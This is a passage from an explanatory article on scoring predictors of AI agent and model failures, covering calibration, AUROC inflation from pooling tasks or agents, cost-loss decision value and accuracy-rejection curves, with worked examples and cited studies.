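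That change alone explains most of the improvement in calibration. The untrained agent's ECE was 0.419, almost exactly the gap between 0.475 and 0.057. Training cut it to between 0.053 and 0.115, but an agent that forecast 0.057 at every step would have had an ECE near 0. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, and the same constant forecast would have scored 0.054. Learning the base rate would therefore have been enough to produce at least 95 percent of the gain in Brier score. The paper attributes much of the drop in both scores to learning the base rate, and uses AUROC as evidence of discrimination.

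The table gives the AUROC for the first three steps of each attempt. Early steps are a fairer test because long attempts are more likely to fail, so an agent could get a high AUROC just by lowering its confidence over time.

| Training reward | AUROC | Gain over untrained agent | 95% interval for gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.689 | | |
| Format only | 0.708 | 0.019 | −0.010 to 0.051 |
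| Brier with spread | 0.761 | 0.072 | 0.026 to 0.112 |
| Balanced Brier | 0.765 | 0.076 | 0.038 to 0.111 |
| Brier with dispersion | 0.790 | 0.101 | 0.069 to 0.134 |
| Balanced with dispersion | 0.737 | 0.048 | 0.002 to 0.086 |

All four calibration rewards improved discrimination, and the success rate stayed about the same. The smallest gain is doubtful because its interval barely excludes zero and the paper makes about 100 such comparisons. Each version also had only one training run, so the differences between the four may be due to chance.

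The gains are modest compared with the large fall in ECE. In the first three steps, where the base rate is 0.201, a constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.161. The untrained agent scored 0.229. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, a skill of 0.02 to 0.15 relative to the constant forecast. They still gained more than Qwen3-8B did from similar training on single answers, which improved its calibration but not its AUROC.

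The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, training raised AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task did not clearly improve. For the first three steps, it was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. These same-task comparisons use only the 7 to 13 tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training, so a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed.

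Results differed in TextWorld, a collection of text-based games. Training with the Brier and spread reward raised AUROC within tasks by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130) over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when the comparison included all steps. In ALFWorld, overall AUROC rose by 0.032 for a larger model with 14 billion parameters, but the test was small.

### Why the average is easier to learn

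A short record is enough to estimate an agent's average failure rate, because the average is a single number. If an agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks, the 95 percent interval for its failure rate is about 13 to 29 percent. A developer can use that estimate to correct every forecast without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

Training works in much the same way at first. When an overconfident agent fails, the Brier reward favors lower confidence, whatever caused the failure. If most attempts fail, confidence falls everywhere. The agent can learn to tell tasks apart when it fails at some much more often than others and the tasks have recognisable features. In the ALFWorld training, six failures in a row at one task lowered the agent's confidence on that task from the first step onwards. Learning to tell apart attempts at the same task is harder, because the agent sees exactly the same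 thing at the first step of every attempt.

Discrimination therefore depends on whether the agent has information that distinguishes its failures from its successes. Sometimes it does, and a different question elicits that information, as with ratings of effort. In other cases it doesn't, because a wrong answer from a plausible web page looks just like a right one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this may be why the two benchmarks differ. In τ-bench the agent has a limited set of actions and a simulated customer who may complain, while on the open web it can go wrong in more ways without noticing.

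Better agents may also have less of this information, because an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 40 of 100 tasks. It notices 20 of them and reports low confidence on those, and it reports the same high confidence on everything else. Its AUROC is 0.75. A newer version notices the same 20 mistakes and corrects them, so it reports high confidence on every task, including the 20 it still fails. Its success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, but its AUROC falls to 0.50. This would fit the change from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash on GAIA, although the published scores can't confirm it.

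Flaws in a benchmark can make failures artificially easy to recognise. According to Princeton's tracker, the GAIA setup once lacked a software component for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included a spreadsheet and had an obvious reason to doubt their answers. Some agents also found the answers online, which would have made them correct and justifiably confident. The Princeton group fixed the spreadsheet fault and blocked the common sites with the answers before publishing its final results. If a firm fixes similar faults in its own tests, its agent's AUROC may fall even though the agent is no worse at judging its ordinary work.

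## How mixing tasks or systems inflates the scores

Failures are also easy to recognise when some kinds of task are much harder than others. Suppose the 600 tasks to which predictor A gave a failure probability of 0.1 were all password resets, the 300 at 0.3 were refunds and the 100 at 0.6 were billing disputes. A would still have an AUROC of 0.83 and a skill of 0.29 on the whole record, even though it had only given each kind of task its own probability. A firm could not use it to find out which billing disputes its agent would get wrong.

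### Two islands with different climates

Meteorologists face the same problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from the island's own climate, so no forecast can do better than describe that climate.

They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When the islands had the same climate, the scores correctly showed no skill. As one island got warmer and the other colder, the pooled skill score and the area under the ROC curve both rose, although the forecasts were still random draws. For example, if the islands' average temperatures are one standard deviation above and below zero, the temperature is above zero on 84 percent of days on one island and 16 percent on the other.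 Forecasting those two percentages gives a Brier score of 0.133. Forecasting the combined base rate of 50 percent gives 0.25, so the island-specific forecasts appear to have a skill of 0.47. This apparent skill comes from the choice of baseline, because 50 percent is not a sensible forecast for either island.

Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts too. They scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, the modern name for Gilbert's measure. Pooling all locations gave a score of 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often rain was heavy enough to count as an event, the groups' scores averaged about 0.28.

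### Two suites of tasks

Suppose the firm's 1,000 tasks come from two suites of 500. The agent fails on 5 percent of the easy suite and 50 percent of the hard one. A predictor that uses only a task's suite gives every task in the easy suite a failure probability of 0.05 and every task in the hard suite 0.50.

| | Easy suite | Hard suite | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 25 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 275 of 1,000 |
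| Brier score, predictor | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Brier score, base rate | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.199 |
| Skill | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The pooled AUROC comes from 199,375 pairs of one failure and one success. In 118,750 of them, the failure is from the hard suite and the success from the easy one, and the predictor puts them in the right order. In 6,250 it is the other way round, and the predictor gets them wrong. The remaining 74,375 pairs come from a single suite and are all ties. So

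AUROC = (118,750 + 74,375 / 2) / 199,375 = 0.78

A reliability diagram would not reveal the problem, because these forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

The size of the effect depends on how much the suites differ. If their failure rates were 20 and 35 percent, there would still be 275 failures, but the same kind of predictor would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.59 and a skill of 0.03. A benchmark's builder can therefore raise most predictors' scores by adding very easy and very hard tasks. Hamill and Juras point out that this also shrinks the gap between good and mediocre forecasts, which makes it harder to tell whether a new method is better.

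Pooling can also hide a predictor's ability. Suppose an agent's stated confidence implies failure probabilities of 0.2 for failures and 0.1 for successes on the easy suite. On the hard suite, where the agent is more overconfident, these probabilities are 0.08 and 0.05. The stated confidence separates failures from successes perfectly within each suite, but its pooled AUROC is 0.40, which is worse than chance.

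Real collections of tasks can differ even more than these two suites. *HalluPrism* (2026) tests ways to diagnose the errors of models that answer questions about images. On a mixture of four datasets, knowing only which dataset a question came from gave an AUROC of 0.976, and adding the model's confidence raised it to 0.986. Within single datasets, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.634 to 0.823.

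### Types of question in a search benchmark

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) gives an example with Brier scores. An AI agent had to answer questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. It could answer from what it already had or search the web first, and a language model forecast its chance of success under each option. The researchers recalibrated these forecasts using 120 earlier questions and tested them on 1,632 new ones of five types.

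| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average success rate over all questions | 0.2145 |
| Average success rate for each type of question | 0.1836 |
| Recalibrated forecast for each question | 0.1797 |

The recalibrated forecasts scored 16 percent better than predicting the overall average for every input. Predicting the average for each of the five types achieves 89 percent of that improvement. Measured against those type averages, the recalibrated forecasts have a skill of only 0.02, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

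That small difference combines gains on some question types with losses on others. On two-step reasoning questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the recalibrated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.224, better than the type average's 0.246. On questions that compare two things, such as which of two people was born first, the forecasts did worse than the type average, scoring 0.058 against 0.039. The agent got more than 95 percent of those questions right, so there was little to gain from giving them different forecasts.

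The comparison is a little unfair to the recalibrated forecasts, because the researchers gave the baseline each question's type, which a live predictor would have to infer. Matching the type averages without seeing the type labels is useful, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts can tell apart two questions of the same type.

The forecasts were also little help in deciding when to search. The benefit of searching varied widely across questions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, but the predictors explained less than 2 percent of this variation. Nearly all of their improvement in Brier score came from forecasting how hard a question was overall, and a hard question may be just as hard after a search.

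### Mixing strong and weak agents

Scores can rise in the same way when a record covers many systems. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to estimate how hard a task is for AI agents before any agent attempts it. Their data cover 497 agents built from 216 models, and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas including coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work.

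They first fitted a Rasch model, in which success depends on ability minus difficulty. They then kept the fitted abilities but replaced the difficulties with deliberately poor estimates.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fitted to actual results | 0.937 |
| Average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled among tasks | 0.610 |

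A predictor that treats every task as equally hard knows nothing about tasks, yet it gets 0.715. The reason is in the formula for AUROC, with ability minus difficulty as the score:

AUROC = P(ability₁ − difficulty₁ > ability₂ − difficulty₂)

where 1 is a randomly chosen success and 2 is a randomly chosen failure. If all the difficulties are equal, they cancel:

AUROC = P(ability₁ > ability₂)

If attempts by several agents are pooled, a predictor that ranks them only by how strong the agent is has an AUROC equal to the chance that a randomly chosen success came from a stronger agent than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This is above 0.5 because strong agents supply more of the successes and weak agents more of the failures. For example, suppose two agents try the same 100 tasks, and one succeeds on 80 and the other on 30. A predictor that gives every attempt by the strong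 agent a failure probability of 0.2 and every attempt by the weak one 0.7 has an AUROC of 0.75.

The benchmark averages are a second source of inflation, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Their rank correlation with the fitted difficulties is 0.519, even though they cannot rank tasks within the same benchmark.

Krsteski and Meyer criticise Ge and colleagues for judging their difficulty predictions by AUROC. The criticism applies more to the raw numbers than to the comparison with their baseline, which used only each agent's average. Ge and colleagues' AUROC of 0.930 for new pairings of model and scaffold also needs a baseline. On the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a predictor that ignored the pairing and used each task's average success rate among other agents got 0.852. Most of the improvement from 0.5 (chance) to 0.930 therefore came from differences in task difficulty.

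Differences between tasks and differences between systems don't always inflate scores equally. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark of agent tasks in ten domains. Predicting failure from the model's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.826 when using only the task's domain and official difficulty tier. Agent ability probably mattered more in Krsteski and Meyer's data because their agents, released between 2023 and 2026, differ so widely.

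### How well difficulty can be predicted within a benchmark

To remove the differences between benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer standardised the fitted difficulties. They subtracted the benchmark's average from each task's difficulty and divided by the benchmark's standard deviation, so the result shows only how hard the task is compared with others in its benchmark. They then tried to predict this number from the task's description.

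One set of features used entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reasoning about each task, and the researchers recorded a small open model's entropy at every token of that reasoning. The full set added entropy from four more models, embeddings, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the description. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and standardised difficulty.

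| Features | Other tasks from the benchmark used in fitting | Benchmark not used in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.399 is useful but modest. In a separate test of the full features, the predictions correctly ordered 68 percent of pairs from the same benchmark on familiar benchmarks and 60 percent on unseen ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results also varied widely across the unseen benchmarks. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing the features for 100 tasks takes only about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten attempts at each task.

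Part of the shortfall may come from the fitted difficulties, which also reflect faults in the tasks. Agents solved one SWE-bench task only 9 percent of the time, far less often than its description suggested, and an OpenAI audit had found that the prompt left out necessary information. Another task was easier than predicted, and the audit had cited it as one models may have seen in training. No predictor could be expected to find such faults from a description alone, though two examples don't show how common they are.

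### Scoring within groups

The safest remedy is to score each system on each suite separately. If the firm needs a single number, it can average the results, but it has to choose the weights and report them. Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy suite and 0.6 on the hard one. Hamill and Juras weight each group by its number of forecasts, which gives 0.75. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count only pairs from the same group and give every pair equal weight. Since 62,500 of the 74,375 same-suite pairs come from the hard suite, this gives 0.65.

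Weighting by tasks is easier to explain and suits a firm that cares equally about every task. Weighting by pairs gives less influence to groups with very few failures, whose AUROCs are the noisiest.

The same choice arises with skill scores. Suppose a predictor has a skill of 0.4 on the hard suite and 0 on the easy one. The firm could average the two, which gives 0.2. It could instead compare the predictor's total Brier score with that of a baseline that forecasts each suite's own failure rate. This gives a skill of 0.34, because the hard suite produces 84 percent of the baseline's error. Both methods correctly give a skill of 0 to a predictor that uses only the suite an input came from.

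Hamill and Juras show how much such weighting can raise a pooled score. In another simulation, the forecasts had no skill on one island and were good on the other. When temperatures on the island with good forecasts became more variable, the pooled equitable threat score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, while the average of the two islands' own scores rose only from 0.21 to 0.27.

They also recommend checking that a forecast of only the local climate shows no skill. The firm can do the same by running its scoring code on a predictor that outputs only each group's failure rate. If the skill isn't 0 and the AUROC isn't 0.5, the code is still counting differences between groups as skill.

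All of these methods have problems with small groups. More than a third of the time, a suite of 20 tasks with a 5 percent failure rate will have no failures, which leaves its AUROC undefined. A baseline taken from the same 20 outcomes is also slightly too good because it is fitted to them, so someone who forecast the true failure rate for every task would get a skill of about −0.05. Taking each group's base rate from earlier tasks is better, as is merging groups with similar failure rates, which Hamill and Juras did with their six rain categories.

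### How narrow the groups should be

The narrowest group is repeated attempts by one system at one task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every attempt a failure probability of 0.1 on the first task and 0.9 on the second has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task. In the collections of repeated attempts they studied, more than 99.9 percent of the pairs used to compute a pooled AUROC spanned different tasks or different models.

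Mixing problems can inflate the scores of predictors meant to detect whether a particular attempt is going wrong. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a probe that reads a model's activations after the first four tokens of its reasoning on a mathematics problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when attempts were compared only with others at the same problem. This second comparison is impossible in a study with only one attempt per problem, so a high AUROC there can't show that the predictor detects anything about the attempt itself. Token probabilities have a similar weakness. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures of certainty on five models, and every measure was better at identifying easy questions than at picking out the right answers to a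 given question.

However, not every predictor should be judged this way. An assessor that sees only the task gives every attempt at it the same forecast, so its AUROC within a task is always 0.5, however good it is. The right group to compare is the set of cases someone has to choose among. For example, a firm deciding which refunds to check should compare refunds with other refunds, while a firm deciding whether to stop a run halfway should compare attempts at the same task.

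### When differences between groups matter

Within-suite scores leave out the most useful information when the choice is between suites. Suppose the firm's staff can take over 500 of the 1,000 tasks in the two-suite example. A predictor that can tell the suites apart, but has no skill within either, is enough to assign them the hard suite. They would then catch 250 of the 275 failures, compared with about 138 if the tasks were chosen at random.

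The same applies to allocating computation. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved 162 tasks by favouring those that seemed easy and likely to use few tokens, compared with 53 by trying all the tasks in turn. Their method used another model's results on the same tasks and no information about how a run was going.

A router, which picks the model to answer each query, also depends on differences between groups. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions of seven types in three languages. Routing with a fixed table got 262 questions right for $3.33 per run, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. A router must predict which of several models will succeed on the same question, so scoring each model separately would miss part of what matters for routing.

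But a firm can make a table like that from a spreadsheet of past results. A more elaborate predictor has to beat the table to be worth building, and the pooled score alone doesn't show whether it does. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) finds that the best learned routers perform about as well as an ideal table that assigns each dataset its most accurate model. They still do worse than a router that always chooses a model that gets the question right, largely because they often miss the right model when only one or a few can answer. To find those models, a router has to tell apart questions within a dataset.

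## Judging a predictor by the decisions it supports

A predictor is worth having if it leads to better decisions than a firm could make without it. Meteorologists measure this with the cost-loss model. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) applied the model to the European Centre's probability forecasts and found that they benefited users more than a yes-or-no forecast from the same weather model.

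### The cost-loss model

Suppose a council can grit a road for a fixed cost or leave it alone and risk a larger loss if ice forms. If the probability of ice is 10 percent, leaving the road alone costs 10 percent of the loss on average. The council should therefore grit when the probability of ice is greater than the cost divided by the loss. As Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*, this ratio is the best threshold for well-calibrated forecasts.

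Checking an AI system's answer is the equivalent of gritting. Suppose a check costs a firm $5 and catches every failure, while an uncaught failure costs $20. The cost-loss ratio is 0.25, so the firm should check any task with a failure probability above 0.25. If it follows predictor A on the record of 1,000 tasks, it checks the 400 tasks with forecasts of 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows costs as multiples of the $20 cost of an uncaught failure.

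| Strategy | Tasks checked | Cost of checks | Uncaught failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Follow A | 400 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Perfect foresight | 200 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Without a predictor, the firm's cheapest option is to check nothing. The value of a predictor is the saving it makes over that option, as a share of the saving from perfect foresight:

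value = (200 − 130) / (200 − 50) = 0.47

Predictor C ranks the tasks exactly as A does, but its forecasts are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. None is above the threshold of 0.25, so C never triggers a check and its value is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would fix this, because the firm would then check the same 400 tasks as with A and pay the same 130. The firm needs a record of past outcomes to find that threshold. It could instead use the same record to recalibrate C, and could then still set the threshold to the cost-loss ratio if costs changed later.

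### How value depends on the cost of a check

The same predictor can be valuable to one firm and useless to another. The table shows predictor A's value at five cost-loss ratios, before and after recalibrating its forecasts to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8.

| Cost-loss ratio | Tasks A selects | Total cost | Cheaper of checking all or none | Value | Value after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0.28 |
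| 0.20 | 400 | 110 | 200 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 130 | 200 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 170 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.17 |

Poor calibration costs money only when it puts a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. At a ratio of 0.08, the firm checks its 600 safest tasks because A forecasts a 0.1 chance of failure for each, though only 5 percent of them fail. At ratios from 0.2 to 0.5, recalibrating A doesn't change any of the firm's decisions.

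Using a bad forecast can also be worse than having none. At a ratio of 0.15, a firm without a predictor should check everything, at a cost of 150. If it followed C's unadjusted forecasts, it would check nothing and lose 200, which gives C a value of −0.42.

Richardson shows that value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and that it then equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. For A, that is 0.85 − 0.2875, or 0.56. If every ratio from 0 to 1 were equally common among firms, the Brier skill score would equal their combined saving from following the predictor, as a fraction of the saving from perfect foresight. For A, that fraction is 0.29.

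Real ratios are probably not spread so evenly. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a ratio of 0.03, a firm should check all 1,000 tasks whatever A predicts, because even the safest group has a failure rate above 3 percent. The firm needs a predictor that can identify a group of tasks with a rate below that, and a predictor with a good skill score may not be able to.

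This is also a reason to supply probabilities and let each user choose a threshold. If A's developer released only a "risky" flag with a threshold of 0.25, a firm with a ratio of 0.5 would lose 230 if it checked every flagged task, but only 200 if it checked nothing.

A predictor's value can also depend on how a firm combines it with others. Suppose an assessor gives a task a failure probability of 0.3 and the system's stated confidence implies 0.8. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right formula depends on where the forecasts come from. The average, 0.55, is right if only one of the two forecasts applies and each is equally likely to be the one. If both are calibrated and rest on independent evidence, the firm should multiply their odds and adjust for the base rate of failure, which gives 0.63 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.87 at a base rate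 of 0.2. If the firm checks tasks with a failure probability above 0.25, it would check this one under either formula. With a threshold of 0.6, it would check the task only if it multiplied the odds.

### Checks that miss failures, and costs counted twice

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) extends the rule to allow for errors that remain after a human check, by adding the probability of such an error to the cost-loss ratio. If that probability is 0.1, the firm's threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and it is no longer worth checking the tasks to which A gave 0.3. This assumes that every checked task has the same chance of still being wrong, whatever its original risk. If checkers instead miss a fixed share of failures, the firm should divide the ratio by the share they catch. If they catch 80 percent, the threshold would be 0.31.

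In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to decide when a language model that moderates online content should pass a case to a person. They estimated that a human review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected mistake. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text cases, they report that costs were $127 when trusting every answer and $38 when using their predictor.

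That is less than perfect foresight would cost, since reviewing only the test set's 135 wrong answers would have cost about $81. The formula used by Bachar and colleagues adds a cost for each missed mistake and subtracts one for each caught mistake, so it counts the avoided loss twice. A rough reconstruction from their published figures that counts it once gives about $127, which means the predictor saved nothing. The predictor was still much better than the best simple rule based on token probabilities, which sent more than twice as many cases to reviewers and would have cost about $229. A threshold chosen with the corrected formula might have saved some money, since reviews this expensive are worthwhile only for answers that are more likely wrong than right.

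### Accuracy-rejection curves

Many firms can't put a price on a failure but can say how many failures they will accept. An accuracy-rejection curve suits these firms. It shows the system's accuracy on the tasks left after the firm rejects the ones the predictor rates riskiest, either by refusing them or by giving them to a person. A's curve has three points, not counting the one where the firm rejects everything.

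| Tasks rejected | Tasks accepted | Failures among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Forecast of 0.6 | 900 | 120 | 87% |
| Forecast of 0.3 or 0.6 | 600 | 30 | 95% |

The firm then reads off the largest share of tasks it can accept within its error tolerance. With A, it can accept every task at a tolerance of 20 percent, 90 percent of tasks at 15 percent, 60 percent at 10 or 5 percent, and none below 5 percent. C has the same curve because only the order of the forecasts matters. A predictor that gives every task the same forecast cannot get the error rate below 20 percent.

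An error tolerance limits the average risk of the accepted tasks, while a cost-loss ratio limits the risk of each one. At a tolerance of 15 percent, the firm can accept the 300 tasks with a 30 percent failure rate, because the 600 safe ones bring the average down to 13 percent. But if a check costs 0.15 of a loss, accepting those 300 unchecked is wasteful. Checking them as well as the riskiest 100 lowers the combined cost of checks and failures from the equivalent of 135 losses to 90. A firm that can estimate its costs should use them instead of an error tolerance.

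The firm should also choose its threshold on one set of tasks and confirm the error rate on another. Even with the threshold fixed in advance, 30 failures in 600 tasks are consistent with a true failure rate from 3.5 to 7 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that a stricter threshold does not always reduce errors. If a model is wrong more often at 100 percent confidence than at 90 percent, accepting only its most confident answers lowers accuracy.

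### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues used accuracy-rejection curves to compare pairs, each made up of a language model and an assessor. PredictaBoard has results for three versions of GPT-4o and 38 open models on the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers built 12 kinds of assessor by combining four ways of turning a question into numbers with three classifiers, and paired each with every model, for a total of 492 pairs.

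Most of the assessors did little better or worse than guessing. Only a few had an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. The table shows the share of questions that some of the best pairs could accept. All the assessors in the table are logistic regressions on OpenAI's embeddings, and the two for the August version of GPT-4o differ only in their settings.

| Model | 20% error | 10% error | 5% error |
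|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 85% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024, first assessor | 81% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024, second assessor | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 5% | 2% |

The high figures at 20 percent error are less impressive than they look. The August version of GPT-4o got 75 percent of all questions right, so the assessor had to remove only a few errors to reach 80 percent. GPT-4o would have got about half of the rejected questions right, so they can't have been very hard. At 10 percent error, the assessor had to find a large group of questions of which GPT-4o answers at least 90 percent correctly, and the group it found contained about a fifth of all questions.

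The best pair also depends on the tolerance. The pair with the May version accepted the most questions at 20 percent error, while each of the two pairs with the August version accepted the most at one of the stricter tolerances. These differences don't show in the area under the curve, which was 0.85 to two decimal places for all three GPT-4o pairs. For a model with 75 percent accuracy, an assessor that guessed would have an area of about 0.75, and a perfect one about 0.97.

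Results were worse on a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors were not trained on. At 20 percent error, the best pair accepted 50 percent of questions. At 10 percent error, the best pair accepted 4 percent, and at 5 percent error no pair accepted any. Part of the drop is due to a change of models, because PredictaBoard has no GPT-4o results on this benchmark. But the open models' best result at 5 percent error also fell, from 3 percent of questions accepted on MMLU-Pro to none on BIG-Bench Hard.

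These assessors are simple baselines that use only the question's text. Better ones, such as probes on a model's activations, may accept many more questions.

### Results for newer models

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested four newer models as code reviewers: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3 and Mistral-medium-3.5. For each of 360 software issues, they collected one proposed change that passed its tests and one that failed. The reviewer and a second model each estimated the probability that a change would fail, and a short program combined the two estimates and applied a threshold.

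The threshold is not quite the cost-loss ratio, because rejecting a change costs something only if the change was good. The program should reject a change when

failure probability ≥ cost of rejecting a good change / (cost of rejecting a good change + cost of accepting a bad one)

This is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally costly and 1/11, or 0.09, if accepting a bad change is ten times as costly.

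With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the program accepted 58 to 68 percent of changes, depending on the reviewer. The published losses imply that 37 to 44 percent of the accepted changes failed, compared with 50 percent if it had accepted everything. When the penalty ratio was ten to one, it accepted none. So newer models still have the problem that PredictaBoard found at strict tolerances. Half the changes in this test were bad by design, so a firm whose agent writes mostly good code could accept more of them.

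Kudum and colleagues also found that stating the ten-to-one cost and its threshold in the prompt shifted models' failure probabilities for the same changes by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in directions that varied between models. For DeepSeek, the shift was not clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the second model raised no warning and the evidence looked clear, Mistral gave exactly the threshold from the prompt as its forecast in 37 of 80 cases. All four models' own decisions to accept or reject led to losses 1.4 to 3.7 times as high as rejecting everything. It is safer to ask for a probability without mentioning costs and apply the threshold in code.

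Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar gap when models could decline questions. When models other than Claude reflected on effort or on all seven ratings, their ratings had a better accuracy-rejection curve than when they reflected on confidence alone, but their choices of which questions to decline did not improve to match. A firm could get more from these ratings by setting the cutoff itself instead of letting the model decide when to decline.

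### When failures are rare

Suppose the agent improves until it fails on only 2 percent of tasks, while A's hit rates and false alarm rates stay the same. A's AUROC is still 0.83. But there are now 49 successes for every failure, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, and the false alarm ratio (the share of alarms that are false) rises.

| Tasks flagged | Hit rate | False alarm ratio, 20% of tasks fail | False alarm ratio, 2% of tasks fail |
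|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 85% | 58% | 94% |

The Brier skill score would be only about 0.10, even after perfect recalibration. Richardson gives a real example, forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2 percent of the time. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06 but a ROC skill score, which rescales AUROC so that guessing scores 0, of 0.65. That is an AUROC of about 0.83, the same as A's.

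Whether 94 percent false alarms is too many depends on how much a failure costs relative to a check. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a check, following A's alarms has a value of 0.56, because the firm catches most failures while checking only 30 percent of its tasks. If a failure costs four times as much as a check, no alarm is worth acting on, since even the riskiest group fails slightly less than 25 percent of the time. The cost-loss model leaves out the possibility that staff will start to ignore alarms that are nearly always false.

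The margin of error of any score for rare failures depends mostly on the number of failures in the record. If a predictor flags 8 of 10 failures, the 95 percent interval for its hit rate is about 49 to 94 percent. If it flags 80 of 100, the interval is 71 to 87 percent. The margin of error on an AUROC of 0.83 is about 0.16 with 10 failures and 0.05 with 100. A hundred failures seems a reasonable minimum for comparing predictors, which takes 5,000 tasks at a 2 percent failure rate. If staff take over the flagged tasks, the firm also has to run the agent on a random sample of them to learn how many alarms were false.

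### Scores for extreme events

Meteorologists have a further problem with rare events. As they raise the amount of rain that counts as an event, hit rates and false alarm rates usually both fall towards zero, so the scores say little about whether forecasts of the most extreme events are any good. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, propose scores that don't shrink in this way. One of them, the extremal dependence index, is

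EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. Random alarms score 0 and the maximum is 1. Because it compares the logarithms of the two rates, the index can settle at a meaningful value even as both rates approach zero. For six years of rain forecasts at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, a closely related score settled near two thirds as the events became rarer.

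Ferro and Stephenson recommend first adjusting the threshold so that the number of alarms equals the number of events. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 1,000 tasks, and a predictor's 20 highest forecasts include 8 of those failures. The hit rate is 0.4, the false alarm rate is 12/980, or 0.012, and the index is 0.66. Their standard error formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.85. With ten times as many tasks and failures, the interval would narrow to about 0.59 to 0.72.

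For a firm, more expensive failures correspond to heavier rain. The firm could calculate the index for failures that cost more than $100, then $1,000, then $10,000, to see whether the predictor gets worse at predicting the most expensive ones. But the cost-loss model is more useful for deciding which tasks to check, because the index doesn't account for the cost of a missed failure or a false alarm.

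### Why scoring only the failures rewards alarmism

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can discredit skilful forecasters, because someone who always predicts disaster will look good whenever a disaster happens. The same problem can arise if, after a serious failure, people ask only which predictor gave a warning.

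The record of 1,000 tasks shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an alarmist predictor gives every task a failure probability of 0.9.

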